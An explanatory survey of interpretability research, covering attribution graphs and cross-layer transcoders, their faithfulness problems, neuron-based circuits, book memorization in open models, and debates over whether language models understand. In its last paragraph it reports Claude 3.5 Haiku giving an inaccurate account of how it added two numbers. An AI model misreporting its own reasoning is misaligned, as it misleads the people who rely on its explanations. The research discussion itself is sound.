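A prediction usually depends on a chain of features, each helping to produce the next. Circuit tracing follows only the features active on one prompt, to avoid sorting through every virtual weight. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and colleagues used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

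### Building the graph

The method begins by replacing the model's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single feed-forward layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that feed-forward layer and of every later one. If aₖ lists the feature strengths at layer k, the transcoder approximates the output of feed-forward layer l as

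ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗ aₖ, summing over all layers k up to l

where the columns of Dₖₗ are the directions that layer k's features write at layer l. This design suits models that strengthen the same feature over several layers in a row, because one transcoder feature can stand for the whole series. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token. Its reconstruction error is 21.7%.

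The transcoder alone is not accurate enough to explain a particular prompt. When it replaced all the feed-forward layers in an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of prompts. This was a hard test, since the researchers used only prompts where the model was right but less than 80% confident. To correct for the inaccuracy when studying one prompt, they add the transcoder's error back at every layer and token. They also freeze each head's attention, and the factors that rescale the activations, at their values from the original run. These steps guarantee that the output matches the model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder and the model reach the output in the same way.

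After this freezing, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold. The total input to a feature is then a plain sum of each earlier feature's strength times its virtual weight, including the paths through the frozen attention heads. Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" has a threshold of 3 and receives these inputs (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
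|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Transcoder errors | | | 0.5 |

The total is 4, so the feature is active. Without "Texas" the total would be 2, and without "say a capital" it would be 2.8, so the feature needs both, like the "hot dog" neuron.

To measure the total effect of "Dallas" on the final answer, we also have to count its indirect effects. In the table, "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to the "say Austin" feature and "Dallas" supplies 7.5%. Suppose that "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", and that "say Austin" supplies 60% of the input to the logit for "Austin". The path through "Texas" then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the path that skips "Texas" has a strength of 0.075 × 0.6 = 0.045. If the matrix A holds all these shares, the sum A + A² + A³ + … gives the total influence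 of every node on every other, because the nth term adds the strengths of all paths with n steps.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Removing the nodes and connections with little influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behavior by 20%. Researchers group the remaining features by hand. For example, when the model forms an acronym from "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts. The three can form one group because only the word's first letter matters here.

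The finished graph is a hypothesis about the model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues change a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Some agreement is guaranteed because their procedure holds the activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which forces direct effects before that layer to match the graph. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

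### From Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The graph contains two routes to this answer. In the stronger one, the model first works out that the state is Texas. Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" separately activate features that make the model output the name of a capital. Together, the Texas and capital-naming features promote "Austin". The weaker route links "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through Texas, as a memorized connection would.

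Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by pushing one group of features at a time to negative values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give an answer that was not a capital.

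They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching group of features for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Because the prompt still contained "Dallas", this is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step. The swap alone doesn't rule out that the California features simply promote "Sacramento" in any context, but the suppression tests show that the "capital" features also contribute to the answer. Some swaps with places outside the United States needed stronger activation, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

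The result does not depend on Anthropic's private model. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and found a Texas group in Gemma 2 2B. They multiplied its features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength. The top answers changed as follows:

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
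|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | Not in the top five | 0.303 |

As in the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, these strengths are far outside the normal range. The swap shows that the features can control the answer, but it doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The Dallas chain leads to the next token, but in rhyming poetry the important word may come many tokens later. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line. At that token, before the model had written any of that line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

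The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. At the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, and when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed its wording to suit "habit". The researchers also suppressed the features for both words and activated a feature for "green" found in another poem. This changed the last word only when done at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word in 70% of cases.

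"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. The transcoder may have lacked the right features for the other half, or the model may not always plan.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested how far this result extends, using four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Changing rhyme features again worked at only one position, but that position was at or next to the last token before the rhyme, where a feature can simply promote the next word. When Jacopin activated a word's feature at the line break and let the model write the whole line, 703 of 720 lines began with that word and the rhyme did not change.

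Jacopin searched for features by the words they promote, which could miss features that represent a plan. A further test avoided this problem by replacing the entire residual stream at the line break with the one from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme followed the other poem in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin interprets the results as limiting where the original finding applies rather than refuting it, because the models tested are much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) support this interpretation in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, where they reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argue that it appears as models grow.

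### Opposites in three languages

The antonym experiments distinguish features for a concept from features for the operation the model applies to it. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and features for antonyms led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language of the prompt and selected the word for "large" in that language. Of the 27 features in the groups shared across languages, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs, so the circuits are similar but not identical.

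The researchers replaced each part in turn:

| Part replaced | Replacement | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Antonym" with "synonym" | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Concept | "Small" with "hot" | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | The prompt's language with another | An antonym of "small" in the new language |

The replacement features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. This is composition, as in Thorpe's eight-unit code, so what the model learns about antonyms in one language can carry over to the others. The answer changed only when the synonym features were at least about four times as strong as on the prompt they came from, and the researchers set them to six times their original strength.

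However, the shared features for "large" often promote the English word more strongly than its translations, and non-English words depend more on the language features.

*circuit-tracer* reproduced the separation of language from content in Gemma 2 2B. The model normally continues "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" (Fact: Michael Jordan plays) with Spanish text about basketball. When Hanna and colleagues suppressed the features for Spanish, the model still wrote about basketball, but in English.

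One link in the antonym circuit is missing from the graph. The antonym features seem to influence "large" mainly by changing attention patterns, which the method treats as fixed. The researchers drew this link as a dotted line and relied on the interventions to support it.

### What the graphs miss

Frozen attention is a major reason the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts. For a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, where the answer is "B", the graph shows that a feature marks B as the correct option. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened when an attention head computed which tokens to attend to. Kamath and colleagues' later method, which splits attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, fills part of this gap.

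The transcoder's errors can also hide the important steps. An error node has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward stops there. When a user scrambled the letters in a request for malware, the model refused, but the graph did not show what had triggered the refusal because almost every node at the scrambled words was an error node.

Some explanations depend on inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people suppress a group of "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know why those features are off, but the graph includes only active features. Comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin, revealed this mechanism.

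Feature splitting makes it hard to combine graphs from different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Grouping features by hand hides this problem within one graph, but it does not show whether the model uses the same mechanism on two prompts.

A graph with no gaps may still describe a computation that the model does not perform. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this in two ways. First, they compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the actual effect of removing the first feature from the model. The rankings by these two measures had a correlation of 0.72. Second, they made the same change in the model and in the corrected replacement, then compared the effects on later activations. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences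 grew rapidly over further layers, so a long chain is less trustworthy than its individual links.

### A transcoder that memorizes

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), which is presented as preliminary, gives a small example of a transcoder that matches a model's outputs on its training data but computes them differently. The model computes the absolute value of each input separately as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two neurons for each. A transcoder trained to imitate it on varied data learned exactly these neurons. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the training data in one experiment. The transcoder learned a feature that detects p and outputs p. The model has no such feature, but the sparsity penalty favors it because it handles p with one active feature instead of three.

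For example, suppose the special feature is p · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and the ordinary features are off. When the input is p, the transcoder gives 1 for each of the first three outputs, matching the model. If x₁ drops to 0.9, the model's outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1, but the transcoder gives 0.9 for all three. An attribution graph would then wrongly show that the second output depends on the first input.

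One possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the model's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. This removed the special feature in Olah's example but left some of the other features slightly distorted. He does not expect matching these responses perfectly to be desirable in a real model, where neurons that serve several features also respond to changes in irrelevant ways.

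Olah notes that an ordinary transcoder can diverge only so far from the model's computation, since it has to reproduce the model's activations after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained, because an early feature can supply the output of a much later layer without going through the steps in between.

### The reward for skipping steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to take shortcuts. In a toy model whose true circuit is known, they represented a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps, which gave the right output but did not show how the model had reached it.

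The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use shows where the incentive comes from. For each feature, it depends on the strength times the length of all the feature's output directions joined into one long vector. Suppose a model uses feature A to produce B at one layer, then B to produce C at a later layer, and that all strengths and lengths are 1. A transcoder can represent this in two ways:

- One feature reads A and writes B, and another reads B and writes C. The combined size is 1 + 1 = 2.
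- One feature reads A and writes both B and C. The size is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41.

The second version has a lower penalty whenever A reliably leads to C in the training data. The actual penalty also passes each size through an S-shaped function that levels off, so a second active feature adds relatively more to the penalty. Adding up the lengths for each layer separately would remove the second version's advantage from joining the vectors, but not its advantage from the S-shaped function.

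The incentive resembles the one behind feature absorption, but here the transcoder loses a step in a chain instead of part of a general feature. In the Dallas example, a transcoder with this fault would exaggerate the shortcut to Austin and understate the path through Texas, so the fault cannot easily explain why the graph contained Texas. It could explain missing intermediate steps elsewhere.

Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged the risk. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened one another. The cross-layer transcoder reduced a path of seven Copenhagen features to features in the first layer and lost this interaction. In defense of the cross-layer design, the researchers argue that it shortens graphs and that a chain of near-copies breaks if the transcoder misses one. They rely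 on interventions to catch serious mistakes.

The evidence from real language models is preliminary. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes give sharply different explanations of the same behavior. At least one explanation must then be wrong or incomplete, but we can't assume it is the cross-layer one without knowing the true circuit.

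The usual scores for graphs do not settle this. The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features and tokens instead of errors. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output runs all the way from the prompt without passing through an error. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
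|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Most of the gap in the last column could come from the length of the paths. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, a two-step path keeps 0.8² = 64% of its influence, while a four-step path keeps 0.8⁴ = 41%. A transcoder that wrongly skips steps would therefore get a higher replacement score. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) raised the average replacement score on 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B from 0.577 to 0.617 by letting layers share a budget of active features, so the graphs have fewer gaps but are not necessarily more faithful to the model.

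### A known mechanism in GPT-2

Researchers can also check the method on a computation they already understand. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should complete the year with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in 2023 that certain neurons lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later ones. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and looked for the same mechanism.

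They found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study, but the results were less clear-cut. One of the most influential features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favor 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a general comparison. A third promoted even numbers after odd starting years. It was also active at "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent contrast in general.

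We would expect narrow features from a method that rewards having few active features, but this replication is only weak evidence that the transcoder is unfaithful. Goodfire selected the features using a single prompt, whereas the original study combined many. Goodfire also measured each feature's direct effect in isolation, and several features together could still implement a proper comparison. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, reports that several groups have replicated many of Anthropic's original findings.

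### Tracing with the model's own neurons

Using the model's own neurons avoids transcoder errors. Researchers had mostly rejected neurons as too polysemantic and too numerous for readable graphs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also presented at ICML in 2026, argues that earlier comparisons were flawed because they often used the output of the feed-forward layer, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

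The researchers estimate each neuron's effect from its activation and a gradient, treating attention and the other nonlinearities as fixed on the current prompt. They then test the selected neurons in the original model, setting all other neurons to their average values. In Llama 3.1 8B, the test sentences required a singular or plural verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". If m is the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb, the faithfulness of a circuit is

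(m with only the circuit − m with no circuit) / (m in the full model − m with no circuit)

A circuit of about 200 neurons preserved the model's choice between two verb forms with a score close to a perfect 1, about as well as sparse-autoencoder features did. This is much easier than reproducing a model's predictions on ordinary text. A high score also means only that these neurons are sufficient for the task, and we may still not understand how they interact. When the researchers tested connections as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections among 1,000 neurons to exceed 80%.

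They also looked for the Dallas circuit in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed the same six groups as in Claude: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing each group except "state" altered the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing "Texas" made the model name other state capitals.

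The groups of neurons represent both concepts, such as Texas, and relations, such as the one between a state and its capital. Changing the strength of a single neuron for this relation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions about different cities. Other labels are less precise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. The match with Claude is still striking, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons knowing which groups they hoped to find.

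*ADAG* (2026), by the same team, is designed to automate this manual step. It groups neurons by how they respond to the input and affect the output, and a language model then describes each group. The state capitals were one of its test cases.

### Comparing measured faithfulness

The published figures measure different things:

| What researchers tested | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder in an 18-layer model | Same most likely token as the model, on hard prompts | 50% |
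| Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder in GPT-2 Small | Token accuracy | 59% |
| Influence between features in Anthropic's graphs | Rank correlation with the effect of removing a feature | 0.72 |
| Anthropic's corrected replacement model | Similarity of an intervention's effects one layer later | About 0.8 |
| About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | Preference for the correct verb that remains | Nearly 100% |
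| About 100,000 connections between neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | Preference for the correct verb that remains | Over 80% |

The neurons' higher scores do not show that neuron circuits are more faithful than transcoder circuits. The first two rows give results from replacing every feed-forward layer and testing on varied text, while the last two give results from keeping the model's own neurons and testing a narrow grammatical choice. The neuron study compared its circuits with sparse autoencoders, not with cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders only with neurons whose weak activations they had set to zero, instead of with all the neurons, a choice criticized in the neuron study. A fair comparison would trace the same prompts in the same model with both methods and check which graph better predicts the effects of new interventions.

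## Whether interacting features explain language understanding

An attribution graph explains one prediction at a time. Hinton makes the much broader claim that understanding language consists of features acting on one another, in both language models and people.

### Hinton's account

Hinton set out this view in June 2025 in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. He started from his family-tree network, which he dates to 1985, a year before he published it. His account contains four claims that could be true or false separately:

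- The network learns to turn words into features, and these features interact to predict the features of the next word.
- It stores no sentences, but it can complete sentences it has never seen.
- Today's large language models descend from it.
- People understand language in much the same way as these models.

In Sana's podcast interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton defined understanding as knowing how to convert symbols into vectors and how the elements of those vectors should interact to predict the vector for the next symbol. He contrasted this with two older views: that thinking applies rules to strings of symbols, and that a sentence is converted into a single "thought vector". In Hinton's view, each word keeps its own vector.

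Hinton's main argument is that good prediction requires understanding. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, he told Mounk that a table of common phrases is enough to guess "chips" after "fish and". But if the text so far is a question, the next word is the first word of the answer, and predicting it well requires understanding the question.

This argument is a good reply to people who think a language model is a table of phrases, but it is weaker as proof of understanding. Real models fall short of the best possible predictions, and they can predict well by mixing general methods with special cases, such as the GPT-2 feature that worked only for the starting year 11.

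Hinton also likes to cite the time he asked GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy. The answer is impressive, but one example cannot show how often the model finds such analogies, or whether its training text already contained this one.

### Features, the next word and the 1985 ancestor

The claim about interacting features has the most experimental support. Researchers have changed features for Texas, antonyms and months inside large models, and the outputs changed accordingly. Two details of the claim need correcting. After "So long and thanks for", a model has to give high scores to both "all" and "the", so its final vector cannot hold only the features of one next word. A model can also represent words beyond the next one, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it represented "rabbit" many tokens before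 the end of the line.

The claim that modern language models descend from the 1985 network is fair if it refers to the basic method of learning word vectors, combining them in layers, and back-propagating prediction errors. But the 1985 network had no attention. In a 2024 interview with the University of Edinburgh, Hinton said that transformers have a basic operation that measures how similar two vectors are, and that this makes them much more powerful. Much of what the previous sections described, such as induction heads and the matching of binding IDs, depends on that operation.

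### Words as blocks that change shape

To explain what happens between the layers, Hinton compares words to Lego blocks with thousands of dimensions. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture he gave in Hobart, describes blocks that bend to suit their context. Each has hands on long flexible arms, and gloves for the hands of other words. Understanding a sentence means bending the blocks until the hands fit the gloves. TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of another talk, identifies the handshakes with the queries and keys of attention. The rest of the picture can be matched to a transformer too:

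| Hinton's picture | Transformer |
|---|---|
| A block's starting shape | The token's vector from the embedding |
| The block bends | Attention and feed-forward layers add to the token's residual stream |
| Hands and gloves | Queries and keys, which W_QK compares |
| The hands change as the block bends | Each layer computes new queries and keys from the current stream |
| What a handshake passes on | The features that W_OV transforms and copies (not in Hinton's picture) |
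| Everything fits together | No exact counterpart |

The last row matters because Hinton describes understanding as giving the words "mutually compatible" features. He compared this to protein folding in a later lecture at Queen's University in Canada, according to a summary by Stellar Moments. A protein moves until it settles into a stable shape, but a transformer stops after a fixed number of layers, whether or not the words' features are compatible.

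In the usual kind of language model, the words also cannot all adjust to one another, because each token receives information only from earlier ones. One of Hinton's examples is "She scrummed him with the frying pan", from which a listener immediately gathers roughly what "scrummed" means. In the model, the vector at "scrummed" can draw on "She" but cannot adjust to fit "frying pan", so the model has to work out the meaning at later tokens, which can attend to both. Hinton's picture better fits models that read in both directions, such as Google's BERT, which learned by filling in missing words.

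### Whole books in the weights

Critics often say that language models only repeat their training text. Hinton replies that they store no text at all. The best test of this comes from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They took 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. For each passage of 100 tokens, they gave a model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

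p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Such a product is tiny unless the model is almost certain of every token. If each token has a probability of 10%, p is 10⁻⁵⁰. Even at 90% per token, p is only 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if p was at least 0.1%, which takes an average of about 87% per token. They then measured how much of a book such passages cover. For two novels, with stricter thresholds, the coverage was:

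| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, p ≥ 1% | The same book, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on a collection that contains both books. Llama 3.1 70B had also memorized George Orwell's *1984* almost completely. But most models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. In Llama 3.1 70B, only about 0.6% of random passages from the whole collection passed the test.

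Chance cannot explain these results. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on books published after their training, the only passages that passed were copyright notices and popular quotations. In one new novel, the most predictable of about 62,000 other passages had a probability of around 10⁻¹⁶.

They then tried to recover a whole book. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it generate 50 tokens at a time, searching for the most probable continuation. The model's input was limited to the last 3,000 tokens, so after the opening it consisted entirely of the model's own output, except for a new chapter heading added whenever the output would have stopped at the end of a chapter. The result had a similarity of 0.992 out of 1 to the 304-page book. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that the model's probabilities are so concentrated on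 the right words throughout this book that the output keeps matching the text.

Hinton's claim is true in the narrow sense that the weights contain no file of sentences for the model to look up, and the model computes *Harry Potter* one token at a time, as it does any other text. But the claim is false if it means that training keeps only general knowledge and discards the exact wording. As Cooper and colleagues argue, the words must be encoded in the weights because they could not come from anywhere else.

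A rough calculation shows why a model can memorize some books but not all its training text. Morris and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that models of this type can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 252 billion bits for 70 billion parameters. An uncompressed novel of 450,000 characters takes 3.6 million bits, which is one 70,000th of that capacity. But Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves less than 0.02 bits for each. For most text, the model can only learn what many passages have in common.

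Memorization makes understanding harder to test, because a model may give a correct answer from memory. It is not in itself evidence against understanding, since people can understand poems they have learned by heart.

### In much the same way as people?

Hinton's claim is about how people process language once they have learned it. When Mounk asked whether babies learn as language models do, Hinton called it "a huge open question". By his figures, a person has a hundred trillion brain connections and lives for about two billion seconds, while the largest models have about a trillion connections and learn from trillions of examples. Nobody knows how the brain works out which connections to strengthen.

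One of Hinton's reasons is historical. According to R&D World, he told a conference that he introduced the 1985 network as a theory of how people learn what words mean, not as a technology. But a theory's purpose is not evidence that it is true. In the Sana interview, Hinton recalled being convinced in the 1980s that another of his inventions, the Boltzmann machine, was how the brain worked, though he now thinks it is not.

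Brain recordings provide more direct evidence. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain corresponds to layered hierarchy of large language models* (2025), Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes on the brains of epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute story. They took each word's vector from every layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, and fitted weighted sums of the vector's numbers to the brain activity at different delays. In Broca's area and other language regions, deeper layers best matched later activity, as we would expect if the brain also refines a word's meaning in stages.

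The match in timing does not show that the stages do the same thing, because any two systems that add context to a word step by step could line up this way. A transformer also uses different weights at each layer, whereas the brain produced this sequence over time within the same small region.

A good match between a language model and brain data can also have a simple cause. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi et al., 2024) reanalyzed data that researchers had used to argue that the two are closely similar. In brain scans of people reading short passages, sentence length, sentence position and fixed word vectors accounted for most of what a trained model could predict. The fixed vectors ignore context, except that pronouns are replaced with what they refer to. Most of the match therefore did not depend on interactions between features, which Hinton's claim is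 about.

Reading times reveal differences between the behavior of people and language models. People slow down at "ran" in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" because they have taken "the deer" as what the man hunted. If people predicted words as models do, the delay should be explained by surprisal, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the word. *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty* (Huang et al., 2024) tested this on 2,000 readers. Surprisal was higher at the words where readers slowed down, but it predicted a much smaller delay than readers showed.

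Oh and Schuler (2023) found that among the models they tested, the larger ones predicted text better but reading times worse (*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*). The larger models underestimated how long people take to read names, and Oh and Schuler suspect that memorization is the reason. So there is decent evidence that people and models extract some of the same information from words, but little evidence that they combine it by the same mechanism.

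### Circuits and approximate symbols

Olah shares Hinton's emphasis on features but asks for more detail. In *Zoom In* (2020), he and his colleagues proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that different networks learn similar features and circuits. On this view, saying that features interact explains little, because an explanation has to name the features and connections behind a behavior and predict what happens when someone changes them, as in the Dallas experiment.

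Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reply in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that large models are too complex to explain from their smallest parts upward, and that researchers should begin with patterns across the whole network. The 99 million virtual weights that remained in a one-layer model after pruning lend this objection some support. But the objection concerns how useful such explanations are, and leaves open whether features and circuits produce the model's behavior. The difficulty of finding the right units is a more serious problem for Olah's view. For example, Llama's method of addition looks like a rotation, a lookup table or a set of heuristics, depending on how researchers analyze it.

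Smolensky gives symbols a larger role. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), he argued that the real laws of thought apply to patterns of activity, and that symbols and rules describe these patterns only approximately, much as Newton's physics approximates quantum mechanics. The binding experiments fit this view well. LLaMA's binding IDs work like labels, but the model confuses IDs whose vectors are close, which would not happen with true symbols.

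In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Smolensky and colleagues designed a symbolic programming language and showed how to translate its programs into transformer weights. This proves that the architecture can process symbols, but not that training produces such programs.

Hinton's position has moved closer to Smolensky's than his attacks on symbolic AI suggest. He told Sana that people do process symbols, but by giving them vectors that interact rather than by checking whether two symbols are identical. He also agrees with the researcher Fernando Pereira that natural language is the only symbolic language we reason in. Binding IDs are internal labels that correspond to no word, so they would be a problem for this last view if people have something similar.

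### Can text alone provide meaning?

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) object to the whole approach. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, or what a speaker wants to convey, which usually concerns the world outside language. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a model trained on text alone has no way to learn the intents.

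They illustrate this with two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and starts to answer in place of one of them. It can pass for that person in small talk. But when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" with the things they refer to.

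Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, which refutes a prediction that many readers took from Bender and Koller's octopus story. It does not quite refute their argument, because the octopus had read only two people's messages, while a chatbot has read countless descriptions of bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could say that the chatbot has learned what people write about bears but still does not know what the words are about.

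Another of Bender and Koller's examples, about computer programs, is easier to test. They argued that a model trained only on program text, without inputs or outputs, could not learn what the programs do. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer on programs that steer a robot around a grid. As the model learned to write correct programs, a probe could read from its activations where the robot would be after each step, although the training text never contained these intermediate positions. However, the training text did show the grid before and after each program ran, and Bender and Koller had excluded such inputs and outputs. The experiment shows that a model can infer hidden states of a small world from text that describes part of it.

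Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) question the definition instead. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* draws on a philosophical tradition which holds that words refer to things through their history of use. Someone who has only overheard the name "Peano" can refer to the mathematician without knowing anything true about him. A language model's words might refer to things in the same way, through the people who wrote its training text.

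Bender and Koller's argument also applies to fewer and fewer systems, because it concerns learning from form alone and many current models train on images as well as text. Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to both. The argument does not rule out that such a model could learn what "bridge" refers to.

### Facts and definitions

Some of these disputes are about how models and people work. Experiments can show whether a model represents "Texas" as an intermediate step before answering "Austin", how much text it has memorized, whether it tracks a robot's position, and whether the features of words interact in the brain as they do in a transformer. Answering the last question will require methods that change how people process a sentence, because matching brain recordings to model activations cannot settle it.

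Other disputes are about what counts as understanding, and they would remain even if everyone agreed on all the results, including the attribution graphs. By Hinton's definition, a model understands language if it turns words into suitable vectors and combines them to make good predictions, so even his 1985 network understood a little about families. By Bender and Koller's definition, neither the model nor the network understands language unless it can recover what a speaker intends.

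The standard has also changed over time. Hinton recalled in the Edinburgh interview that AI researchers in the 1970s considered it proof of understanding when a program could follow an instruction to put a particular block in a blue box. That program used symbolic rules. He complained that critics of neural networks would now dismiss the same behavior as statistical correlation, "as if statistical correlations aren't understanding".

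*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) makes the question more precise by distinguishing three kinds of understanding: having a feature that unites the many appearances of a thing, tracking facts about the world, and having a circuit that replaces a list of memorized cases with a principle. A model can have one of these without the others, and researchers can test for each. The paper concludes that models understand in some of these ways, but that they differ from us because they tend to run several mechanisms in parallel. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method children learn at school, but its attribution graph showed two parallel paths.
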